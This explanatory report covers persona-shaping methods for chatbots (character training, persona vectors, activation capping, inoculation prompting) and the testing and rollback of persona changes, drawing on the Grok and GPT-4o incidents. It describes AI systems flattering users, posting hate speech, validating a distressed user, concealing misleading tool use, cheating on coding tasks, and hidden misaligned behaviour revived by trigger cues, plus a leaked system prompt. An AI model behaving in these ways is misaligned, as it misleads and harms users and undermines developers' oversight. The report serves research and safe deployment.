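A developer who wants to change one trait of a chatbot, such as its sense of humour, needs a method that leaves its other traits alone. The most familiar methods describe the desired character in words, either in the system prompt or in a document that guides training. Researchers can also adjust a model's activations directly, or word training prompts so that the model doesn't absorb an unwanted trait. All of these methods work to some extent, but their side effects are easy to miss.

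### Describing the character in words

A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so habits from training can still show up. Character training builds the personality into the weights. Lambert reports that Anthropic first did this with Claude 3. Researchers write down the traits they want. The model then writes user messages that are relevant to a trait, replies to them, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait. These rankings replace human ratings, though researchers still check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

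Anthropic also describes the character it wants in a document it calls a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it in training to generate examples and rank replies. The constitution relies more on principles than on rigid rules, but it includes a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

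OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Lambert values such documents because they let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its designers intended. But they don't show how hard a company works to make its models follow them, and a mediocre specification that a company takes seriously may do more good than an excellent one it neglects.

The companies keep most of their methods private. In the most detailed public test, *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on 11 personas, including "loving", "sarcastic" and "misaligned". They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. One statement for the humorous persona allows gentle teasing "provided it remains respectful", a limit that xAI's retired line about offending people lacked.

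A second model then read the constitution and answered prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts as it normally would. The researchers trained the small model towards the first set of answers and away from the second. The small model then wrote 10,000 texts about its own character and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides, and the researchers trained it on these too.

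To test how firmly the personas held, Maiya and colleagues told each model to drop any role play and answer as its real self, then used a classifier to predict the persona from the reply. Models with only a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering held up better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and character training did best on average. A language model judge also rated the character-trained replies more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. This firmness helps only if the persona is the right one, because an instruction would be less likely to correct the misaligned persona that the same method produced.

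Character training also changed traits that the constitutions did not mention. The researchers had the models choose between two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, and recorded which one appeared in the reply. After training on the loving constitution, the models showed traits such as arrogance less often, although the constitution described only wanted behaviour. This helps when the opposite of a wanted trait is a fault, but training a sarcastic persona might also make the model less patient, which the developer would not want.

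Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned persona noticeably reduced general ability, but their scores are more mixed. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. Its score on a test of common sense rose by more than ten points, and the other two models showed no such fall in truthfulness. Given what Ibrahim and colleagues found about warm models, a developer should probably take Qwen's drop seriously. Maiya and colleagues did not measure how often any of the personas insulted people.

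### How persona vectors work

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour as it runs, without new instructions or training. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recalls an early demonstration in which researchers amplified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began talking about the bridge. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues applied the idea to character traits. They used the term "persona vector" for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait.

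Lambert sets out the method. The developer starts with a trait and a short description of it, and a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both kinds of prompt. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and the developer records its activations at one of them, averaged over all the words of each reply. The persona vector is the difference between the two group averages:

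v = mean(with trait) − mean(without trait)

To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations h at every step of writing a reply:

h' = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Lambert describes a vector for "evil" producing slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, suggestions of manipulation and deception at 1.5, and extreme content at 2.5.

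As an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer has two activations (real layers have thousands). Two contemptuous replies give (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6). Two respectful replies give (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The vector for contempt is therefore v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4).

Now a user sends a new message, and the activations are h = (4, 5). Their projection onto v measures how far they lie in the direction of contempt. It is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the length of v, which is 5:

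(4 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 6.4

The same calculation gives 7.8 for the average contemptuous reply and 2.8 for the average respectful one, so h is close to the contemptuous average. Steering with α = −0.5 changes h to (4, 5) − 0.5 × (3, 4) = (2.5, 3). Its projection is now 3.9, which is much closer to the respectful average.

A developer can also use the projection only for monitoring. The projection at the last word or word piece of the prompt predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply, before the model has written any of it. The developer of a bot that posts in public would then have time to hold the reply back.

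The example also shows how steering can cause side effects. Steering lowered both numbers, so if the second also contributed to playfulness, the reply would be less playful as well as less contemptuous.

A developer who steers a model to be "more playful" and "less rude" can't assume that it will become both. Lambert describes experiments with ten vectors for the "Big Five" personality dimensions, in which nine of the ten traits rose almost exactly in proportion to α. Adding the vectors for "inventive" and "outgoing" together raised measured extraversion by 1.13 points and openness by 0.20. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, rejects the idea that traits can be adjusted independently, like sliders. Some traits weakened each other when combined, but only when both had to come from steering. Traits that a model already showed by default were stable.

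### Steering after training or during it

If fine-tuning has made a model more likely to hallucinate, or state invented things as fact, the developer can subtract the hallucination vector every time the model runs. The alternative, preventative steering, adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning. Because the vector already pushes the activations towards the trait, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. The developer then removes the vector before releasing the model.

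Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared steering a model during training with steering it afterward. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training data ended, each in 20 phrasings. They were concerned that learning new facts could encourage hallucination, because to the model a new fact looks much like an invented one. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. When each kind of steering was set to the strength that returned hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 37% with steering after training and 79% with steering during training.

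Steering after training also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while preventative steering preserved it. The score hardly changed even when Chen and Arditi used preventative steering with harmless training data. A developer would choose preventative steering based on these results.

A steady knowledge score doesn't rule out other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that made them hallucinate or flatter users. Fine-tuning alone brought the trait to between 89% and 100% on their scale. The table shows how much of the trait remained with the strongest preventative steering, and how often harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded without and with that steering.

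| Model and unwanted trait | Trait remaining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, flattery | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, flattery | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, flattery | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |

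Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that the steering mostly counteracted this. This side effect was welcome but unintended, and the results for flattery were mixed. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench showed no change, but the share of unsafe requests that the model answered on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%, which a developer who ran only HarmBench would have missed.

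Each of these figures comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise. Tang and colleagues may have left so much of the trait in place because they steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at every layer. Developers also cannot count on repairing the weights afterwards, since the three edits Nadaf tried on misaligned models did not remove the tendency.

### Screening training data

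Persona vectors can also help a developer find troublesome training examples before using them. According to Lambert, the developer compares an example's activations with the model's own along a persona vector. With the invented vector above, a training reply might project at 7 where the model's own reply to the same message projects at 3. The difference of 4 would mark the example as likely to push the model towards contempt, so screening could in principle catch condescending asides that a word list misses.

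Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested how well such screening predicts harm, using their false but harmless statements about news events. The false datasets projected higher than true ones on vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the method detected something that content filters almost entirely missed. But it gave similar readings for the two ways of presenting each falsehood, although one usually misaligned the model more than the other. A high reading is a good reason to inspect a dataset, but a developer can't judge from a moderate one how much damage the data will do.

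### The assistant axis and persona drift

A persona vector measures one trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a model has moved from its default character as a whole. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how much they resembled the default assistant. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average for the default assistant minus the average for the roles.

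The evaluator, reviewer and consultant personas lie near the assistant's end, and the bard and ghost personas lie far from it. Of 240 traits, the least like Llama's default were "edgy", "petty", "irreverent", "sarcastic" and "flippant". A developer who wants a livelier chatbot might ask for several of these, and tuning for them probably moves the model away from its default.

Lu and colleagues assigned a role in the first turn of a conversation and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the default assistant persona, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A sarcastic persona can therefore be far from the default and still behave well, though it has lost some of the protection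 that the default provides.

A model can also move away from its default persona without being given a role or tricked, which the researchers call persona drift. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation and another language model as the user. The models stayed close to their default in conversations about programming and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one example, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're not losing touch with reality."

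The model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message and much less on its earlier position, so the word "drift" is misleading if it suggests a slow slide. Practical questions brought the model back towards the default. It moved away when users made emotional disclosures, demanded that it describe its inner experience, or requested a particular voice, such as by asking it to make a text "rougher, more ironic".

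To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues cap the activations. Ordinary steering adds the same vector all the time, whereas capping acts only when the projection onto the assistant axis falls below a threshold τ:

h' = h − v × min(projection − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If the projection of h onto v is at or above τ, the minimum is zero and h does not change. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that v = (0.8, 0.6), h = (1, 2) and τ = 3. The projection is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, which is 1 too low, so h' = (1, 2) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, 2.6), which has a projection of 3.

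The researchers set the threshold near the default assistant's typical value and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the models with prompts that assign a harmful persona and then ask for something harmful. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave a quarter or more of them working.

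Capping seems well suited to a chatbot whose default persona is the one the developer wants. It is less obviously useful for a deliberately irreverent chatbot, since the cap would pull it back towards the default, consultant-like persona. A developer could perhaps calibrate the threshold on the irreverent persona instead, but Lu and colleagues did not test that. They also measured harmful advice rather than insults.

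### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting addresses the same problem as preventative steering, but does so with a written instruction. Suppose a developer has training examples that are funny but also rude. The developer adds an instruction to be rude during training and removes it afterward. Because the instruction already accounts for the rudeness in the examples, training is less likely to make the model rude in general.

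Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried something close to this. They trained a model on replies that were both playful and brief, while instructing it to be brief. Once the instruction was removed, the model was almost as playful as one trained the ordinary way, but had learned almost none of the brevity. Persona developers hope for this kind of result, although cruelty may be harder to separate from playfulness than brevity is. In some of their tests, training also pushed a trait below its original level.

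The instruction works well only if it brings out the unwanted trait, which can be difficult with a well-behaved model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to give bad advice often had little effect, perhaps because the model refused. The researchers wrote ten versions of one prompt, and the best told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used inoculation in reinforcement learning where models learned to cheat on programming tasks. Inoculation reduced the resulting broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

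### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

A model can pass the usual tests after inoculation and still have learned the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model gave no misaligned answers under ordinary prompts, but "You are evil" easily drew them out. Prompts about programming, including "You write secure code", also did.

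Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in two other common remedies, mixing bad examples with harmless ones and training on harmless examples afterwards. They asked the models the eight open questions from the original insecure-code experiment twice, once plainly and once with a cue that resembled the training data. In the first three rows of the table, the cue was a system prompt with an instruction to answer in the format of Python code. In the last row, the user mentioned preparing material for a class.

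| Model and training | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

Some remedies were worse than others. Later training on harmless data left only a little of the unwanted behavior in GPT-4o, while mixing the training data hid a lot of it. When GPT-4o was trained on code requested for teaching, the cue had hardly any effect.

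Inoculated models reacted to cues that had no obvious connection with their training. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code and then gave it harmless system prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" was enough to produce misaligned answers. Such answers were especially common with a prompt that combined two of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's posts, one about not being afraid to offend and the other about reflecting a post's tone.

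The same prompt did not misalign the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code. A developer therefore can't judge a system prompt without considering the model's training, because wording that is safe with one version could set off hidden behaviour in the next. The result isn't evidence that Grok had learned anything similar, and the test questions were nothing like the hateful threads in which Grok went wrong.

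In a further experiment, researchers trained models on the examples based on Hitler's biography, inoculating some with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the test question repeated a formatting request from those examples, models trained without inoculation said they were Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did, but restoring the instruction brought the rate close to 100%. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate varied between training runs, from 0% to as high as 90%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the persona. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and only prompts very close to it triggered the persona, so the exact wording seems to matter a lot.

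Anthropic's good results may still hold, because its models learned from their own replies and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that both reduce misaligned answers. When GPT-4.1 was inoculated on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time once the instruction was restored, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. In a similar test, training DeepSeek-V3.1 on reasoning as well as answers lowered the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. Neither change eliminated misaligned answers, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning itself.

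### What developers use in products

Developers of commercial chatbots openly use system prompts and character training. Maiya and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec. Anthropic uses its constitution and inoculation prompting. After the goblin episode, OpenAI used simpler fixes, such as filtering data and removing a reward.

Methods that act on activations are still used mainly in research. Dubiński and colleagues say preventative steering is not commonly part of commercial training. Lu and colleagues describe using capping in a product as an open challenge, and they tested no leading commercial models and none that reason before answering.

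| Method | What it changes | What it costs | How it fails | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The context | A little computing for each reply | The model drops the character | Products |
| Character training | The weights | New data, training and checks | Other traits change too | Products |
| Steering after training | Activations in every reply | Knowledge and sometimes coherence | Strong steering damages good replies | Mainly research |
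| Preventative steering | The weights, through altered training | Some of the new learning | Part of the trait remains, refusals change | Mainly research |
| Activation capping | Activations below a threshold | Calibration for each model | Many harmful prompts still work | Research |
| Inoculation prompting | The weights, through reworded training prompts | Almost nothing extra | Related prompts bring the trait back | Anthropic's training of Claude |

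Persona vectors and capping require reading or changing a model's activations, so only the model's developer or someone who runs a model with downloadable weights can use them. A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't, but it can use inoculation if the service offers fine-tuning, because inoculation requires only control of the training prompts.

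## Testing and releasing a persona change

Every way of steering a persona can have side effects, so a developer has to test the new version before releasing it. Ordinary tests are good at measuring what a chatbot does often, such as answering questions correctly. Offensive replies are harder to catch because they are usually rare, depend on what users write, and appeal to some users. A developer can improve its chances of finding them before release, but some will appear only afterward, and the damage then depends on how fast the developer can undo the change.

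### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a developer tests a new persona on 10,000 typical messages and finds no offensive replies. If each reply has the same chance p of being offensive, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. A chatbot that writes a million replies a day could pass this test and still produce about 300 offensive replies daily.

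If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chatbot will give about ten offensive replies a day, but the same test will produce none about 90% of the time, since 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90. A staged rollout, in which the developer first releases the change to a small share of users, doesn't help much either. With 1% of the traffic, the new version writes 10,000 replies a day, so it produces one offensive reply every ten days on average.

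| True rate of offensive replies | Number per day at full release | Chance that 10,000 test replies contain none | Test replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Average wait for one in a 1% rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Below 0.01% | 3,000 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 37% | 30,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90% | 300,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99% | 3 million | 100 days |

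The last column shows how long it takes for an offensive reply to occur, but someone still has to notice it. If users report one in ten of these replies, the ten-day wait becomes a hundred days before the first report.

The arithmetic also holds only if the test messages resemble real ones. If none of the 10,000 messages comes from a hostile thread, a clean result is almost no evidence of how the chatbot will behave in one. Generating 100 replies to each of 100 messages is a weaker test than generating one reply to each of 10,000 different messages, because failures tend to cluster on particular inputs.

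Developers often run an A/B test as well, in which they give some users the new version and compare their ratings with everyone else's. Ten terrible replies in a million are too few to visibly change the average rating, and some of the users who receive them may even approve. The users who goaded Grok into praising Hitler got the replies they wanted, and the people those posts insulted weren't rating them.

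### Testing where failures are likely

A developer can find rare failures with far fewer tests by choosing the inputs. Suppose that all the offensive replies occur in hostile threads, and that these make up one conversation in a thousand. An overall rate of 1 in 100,000 is then 1 in 100 within those threads. Testing 300 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Reaching the same chance with ordinary messages would take 300,000 of them.

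For a bot like Grok, the test inputs should be whole threads, including coded insults, leading questions and some of the bot's own earlier replies. A single rude message would not reproduce the mirroring that xAI described. After fine-tuning, it also makes sense to include wording from the training data, since Dubiński and colleagues found that such cues can bring back behaviour that plain questions don't trigger.

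A targeted test is more useful for comparing the old and new versions on the same inputs than for forecasting how often users will see offensive replies, because the developer seldom knows how common the tested kind of thread will be. Suppose a developer runs both versions on 1,000 hostile threads. In 5 threads only the old version is offensive, and in 20 only the new one is. If both were equally prone to offence, the new version would be the offensive one in 20 or more of those 25 threads only about 0.2% of the time. Staff can also read the 25 pairs of replies to see what changed, which is far less work than reading all 2,000 replies.

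Even so, inputs that caused trouble for old models can be a poor guide to how a new one will behave. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real messages that previously led its models to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at cases where the rate of some misbehaviour in ChatGPT had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions. Tests with the challenging prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 of 13 cases, about what guessing would achieve.

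### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had better results with ordinary conversations. They cut off recent ChatGPT conversations after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. This method predicted the direction of change in 12 of the same 13 cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the predicted rates and describes the method as an addition to the company's other safety checks.

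Assuming that nothing would change was a strong baseline. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better because of it. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it flagged 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost 100% of those from traditional tests.

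However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A chatbot that sends a million replies a day could stay below that rate and still produce nearly five offensive replies daily, so targeted tests remain necessary.

The replay also has to match the live product. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, mainly because their test environment differed from the real one. Similarly, a replay that bypassed the software upstream of Grok's model would have missed the July 2025 fault.

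Replayed conversations come from people who were using the previous version. This caused little error with ChatGPT, but a public bot can attract different users within hours of a change, as Grok did when far-right accounts noticed its replies. Replaying the previous week's threads would probably have underestimated the offensive replies that followed.

Outside researchers seldom have real conversations to replay because, as OpenAI acknowledges, user chats are private. OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The results were less accurate but still informative, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Grok's public threads offer an unusual opportunity because anyone can collect them, as Migliarini and colleagues did, but a researcher would need the current system prompt to replay them faithfully.

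### What automated graders get wrong

Developers can't read a million test replies, so they use another model to grade them. When failures are rare, even an accurate grader produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 replies in a million are offensive, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,010 replies, of which about 1,000 are harmless. People have to read the flagged replies before concluding that the new persona is worse.

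Comparing two versions removes this problem only if the grader makes the same mistakes on both, which is unlikely when the persona changes. The grader in megasilverfist's experiment marked down swearing even when told to ignore it, so it would rate a cheerful persona that swears as more hostile than it is. A grader could also miss condescension in polite language and rate a contemptuous persona as inoffensive.

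A grader also measures only the behaviours somebody thought to ask about. Williams and colleagues had a separate process search the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and found that it would have caught the calculator habit before GPT-5.1's release. That process looked for models acting against their instructions or deceiving users, so a developer worried about a persona would have to look for changes of tone as well.

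### What the tests missed in GPT-4o

OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 update, even though it was common enough for users to notice within days. OpenAI says it ran several kinds of check. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Safety tests, which could block a release, focused on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

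The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". Nobody had told them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as models mirroring users.

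OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable test results and a few testers' unease. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects remarked that it can be very difficult to pick out what is wrong with a model, and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky". But the A/B test was weak evidence against the testers' concerns, because users tend to like flattery and the result would have been favourable whether or not the model had the fault.

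OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with personality or other behaviour, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other tests and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be small, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future and list their known limitations.

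OpenAI seems to have kept at least some of these promises. The replay method substantially improves its tests. Hands-on testing also worked when OpenAI tried GPT-5.5 in its coding agent, since employees noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction to avoid them and released the model anyway, which was reasonable for such a harmless quirk. This case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if testers had a vague feeling that a popular new persona was contemptuous.

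### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI made three promises after the "white genocide" replies of May 2025. In the statement that IT-Online quotes, it said that it would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review "every prompt change", prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

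The first promise, to publish its prompts, is the easiest to check. xAI began publishing them, and on 15 July 2025 Willison (2025) could link to the exact edit in which xAI told Grok 4 not to adopt Musk's views. But the line about offending the politically correct was missing from the published history, so Willison concluded that updating the collection by hand was "clearly not adequate" and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

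xAI later stopped updating Grok's published prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company with publishing its prompts regularly, but in September 2026 the code-sharing page of SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, listed their last update as 18 November 2025. The company had updated several of its other projects within the previous few weeks.

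The prompts probably changed during those ten months. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts from many companies, includes instructions for Grok 4.2 with several personalities, but that version does not appear in the list of published prompts in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The release of Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July, is weaker evidence, because the company had not yet added that model to its consumer apps or to X.

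There is less evidence about the review of edits. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI did not explain how somebody had got round its process in May, and xAI has not described its new checks in detail. The promised rule about employees editing the prompt might not have applied to the July fault, because a software update restored the old instructions. A better safeguard would compare the complete text that reaches the model with the version that reviewers approved, and stop the release if they differ.

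The monitoring team either was not yet operating by July or did not work well. Grok kept posting for hours after xAI noticed the bad replies. xAI then said it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posts it, but did not answer when PolitiFact asked what steps it was taking. A week later, Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying it was "actively monitoring" Grok 4 and would make further adjustments.

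In March 2026, users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments, and it posted profanities about Islam and Hinduism. It also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 people. Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) relayed a Sky News report that X's safety teams were urgently investigating. According to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026), an X executive told British MPs that the company had acted on the posts and engineers were working to prevent a repeat.

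These users had asked for vulgarity, so the case differs from Grok's unprompted remarks in 2025, and nobody has shown that a persona change caused it. It is still evidence that the July safeguard did not reliably block hate speech before posting, because a reliable filter would have stopped racist abuse even if users had asked for it.

### What developers disclose in 2026

Forkast pointed out that Grok 4.5 went on sale without a safety report. The report followed about a week later. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 1.1% of requests it should have refused, or 0.73% when users tried to trick it. It also reports rates of 20.4% for political and other bias and 0.01% for sycophancy.

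The sycophancy figure measures only the average drop in accuracy when a question comes with misleading context from the user. A model could score perfectly and still flatter its users as GPT-4o did. None of the tests in the card measures how often Grok insults people unprompted or joins in with a hostile thread, although SpaceXAI planned to add the model to X later. Given Grok's history, SpaceXAI has good reason to run such a test and publish the results before adding the model to X.

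OpenAI discloses more about its testing, but much of it concerns other dangers. It says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. It also reports safer responses to difficult requests from real users and from people deliberately trying to make the model fail. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious warnings as with the previous model. That result is useful evidence about a coding agent, but it reveals little about whether the chatbot is rude.

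Anthropic is the most open developer about the instructions it gives its chatbots. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps and logs changes to them, but doesn't publish the descriptions of the model's tools. The institute found no similar disclosure by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. By April 2026, Willison (2026) was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the system prompts for its chat products. Outsiders can use the dated record to test an old prompt against a new one, but they can't use it to identify changes in training.

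The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to include the system prompt in a report on the model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. These reports could give the authorities a record of the prompt even where the public has none, but a report is unlikely to capture a prompt that the company edits several times a month.

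### Undoing a change

If tests can't rule out rare failures, the developer needs a reliable way to go back to the earlier persona. In the known cases, going back took anywhere from hours to months.

| Incident | First correction | Time before it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Restored the earlier system prompt | A few hours | New promises about review and monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025 | Switched off replies on X | About 16 hours | Replies returned after more than three days |
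| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Edited the system prompt | About two days after full release | Restoring the old model took about 24 hours |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | Retired the Nerdy personality | About four months after the first check | The habit reappeared in GPT-5.5 |

Most of the delay in the Grok and GPT-4o cases came from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. A slower rollout would have reduced the harm in the meantime. OpenAI took only two days to give everyone the GPT-4o update. If it had limited the update to 1% of users over the weekend, the other 99% would never have seen the flattery, which was common enough to show up in a small group. A small first stage is less informative about rare abuse on a public bot, because attackers copy successful wording from one another and may not start doing so until many people can see the replies.

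Reversing a system prompt is fast because new conversations use the old text as soon as it is restored. Replacing a model is slower because the company has to load different weights on every machine that serves it, and OpenAI went slowly to keep the service stable. Both methods work only if an earlier version without the fault exists. When a habit has spread through several generations of training, as the goblin habit did, going back far enough would lose much of what the newer models can do. The developer then has to correct the training and wait for the next model.

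An emergency instruction can help in the meantime. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) compares versions of the GPT-4o prompt that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. The new version replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that a model told not to flatter might learn to avoid flattery only "when it'll be obvious". This risk is greater when a company trains a model against flattery, but an instruction may also remove only the most blatant cases.

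It is often unclear who can order a reversal. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o incident do not say who made the decision. The Future of Life Institute has similar concerns about releases in general. It could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives, and it urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its safety advisers. It found no procedure at xAI linking failed safety thresholds to release decisions.

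A sensible rule for personas would let any engineer on duty restore an approved earlier prompt immediately but require a second person's approval for new wording. Nolan reported that in February 2025, a single xAI employee could change the live prompt without approval.

Developers also need to store old versions carefully. The July incident was possible only because a software update could still load instructions that xAI had retired. A developer has to keep earlier prompts to be able to return to them, and should label the ones it withdrew because of problems so that no person or program restores them by mistake.

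## Establishing and reporting the cause

A developer can stop offensive replies by undoing a change and still not know what caused them. After Grok's offensive posts in July 2025, xAI changed the bot's instructions, software and filtering within days. Grok then behaved better, but no one could tell from the improvement alone which change had mattered. A developer that guesses wrong may leave the real cause in its next release.

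### Which evidence deserves most trust

The best evidence comes from the developer's logs, provided they contain the full input to the model before each reply and identify the version of the weights and filters. Engineers can then reproduce an offensive reply and remove parts of the prompt to see when the model stops producing it, a method called ablation. Outsiders rarely see the full results, and the company has an interest in how they turn out.

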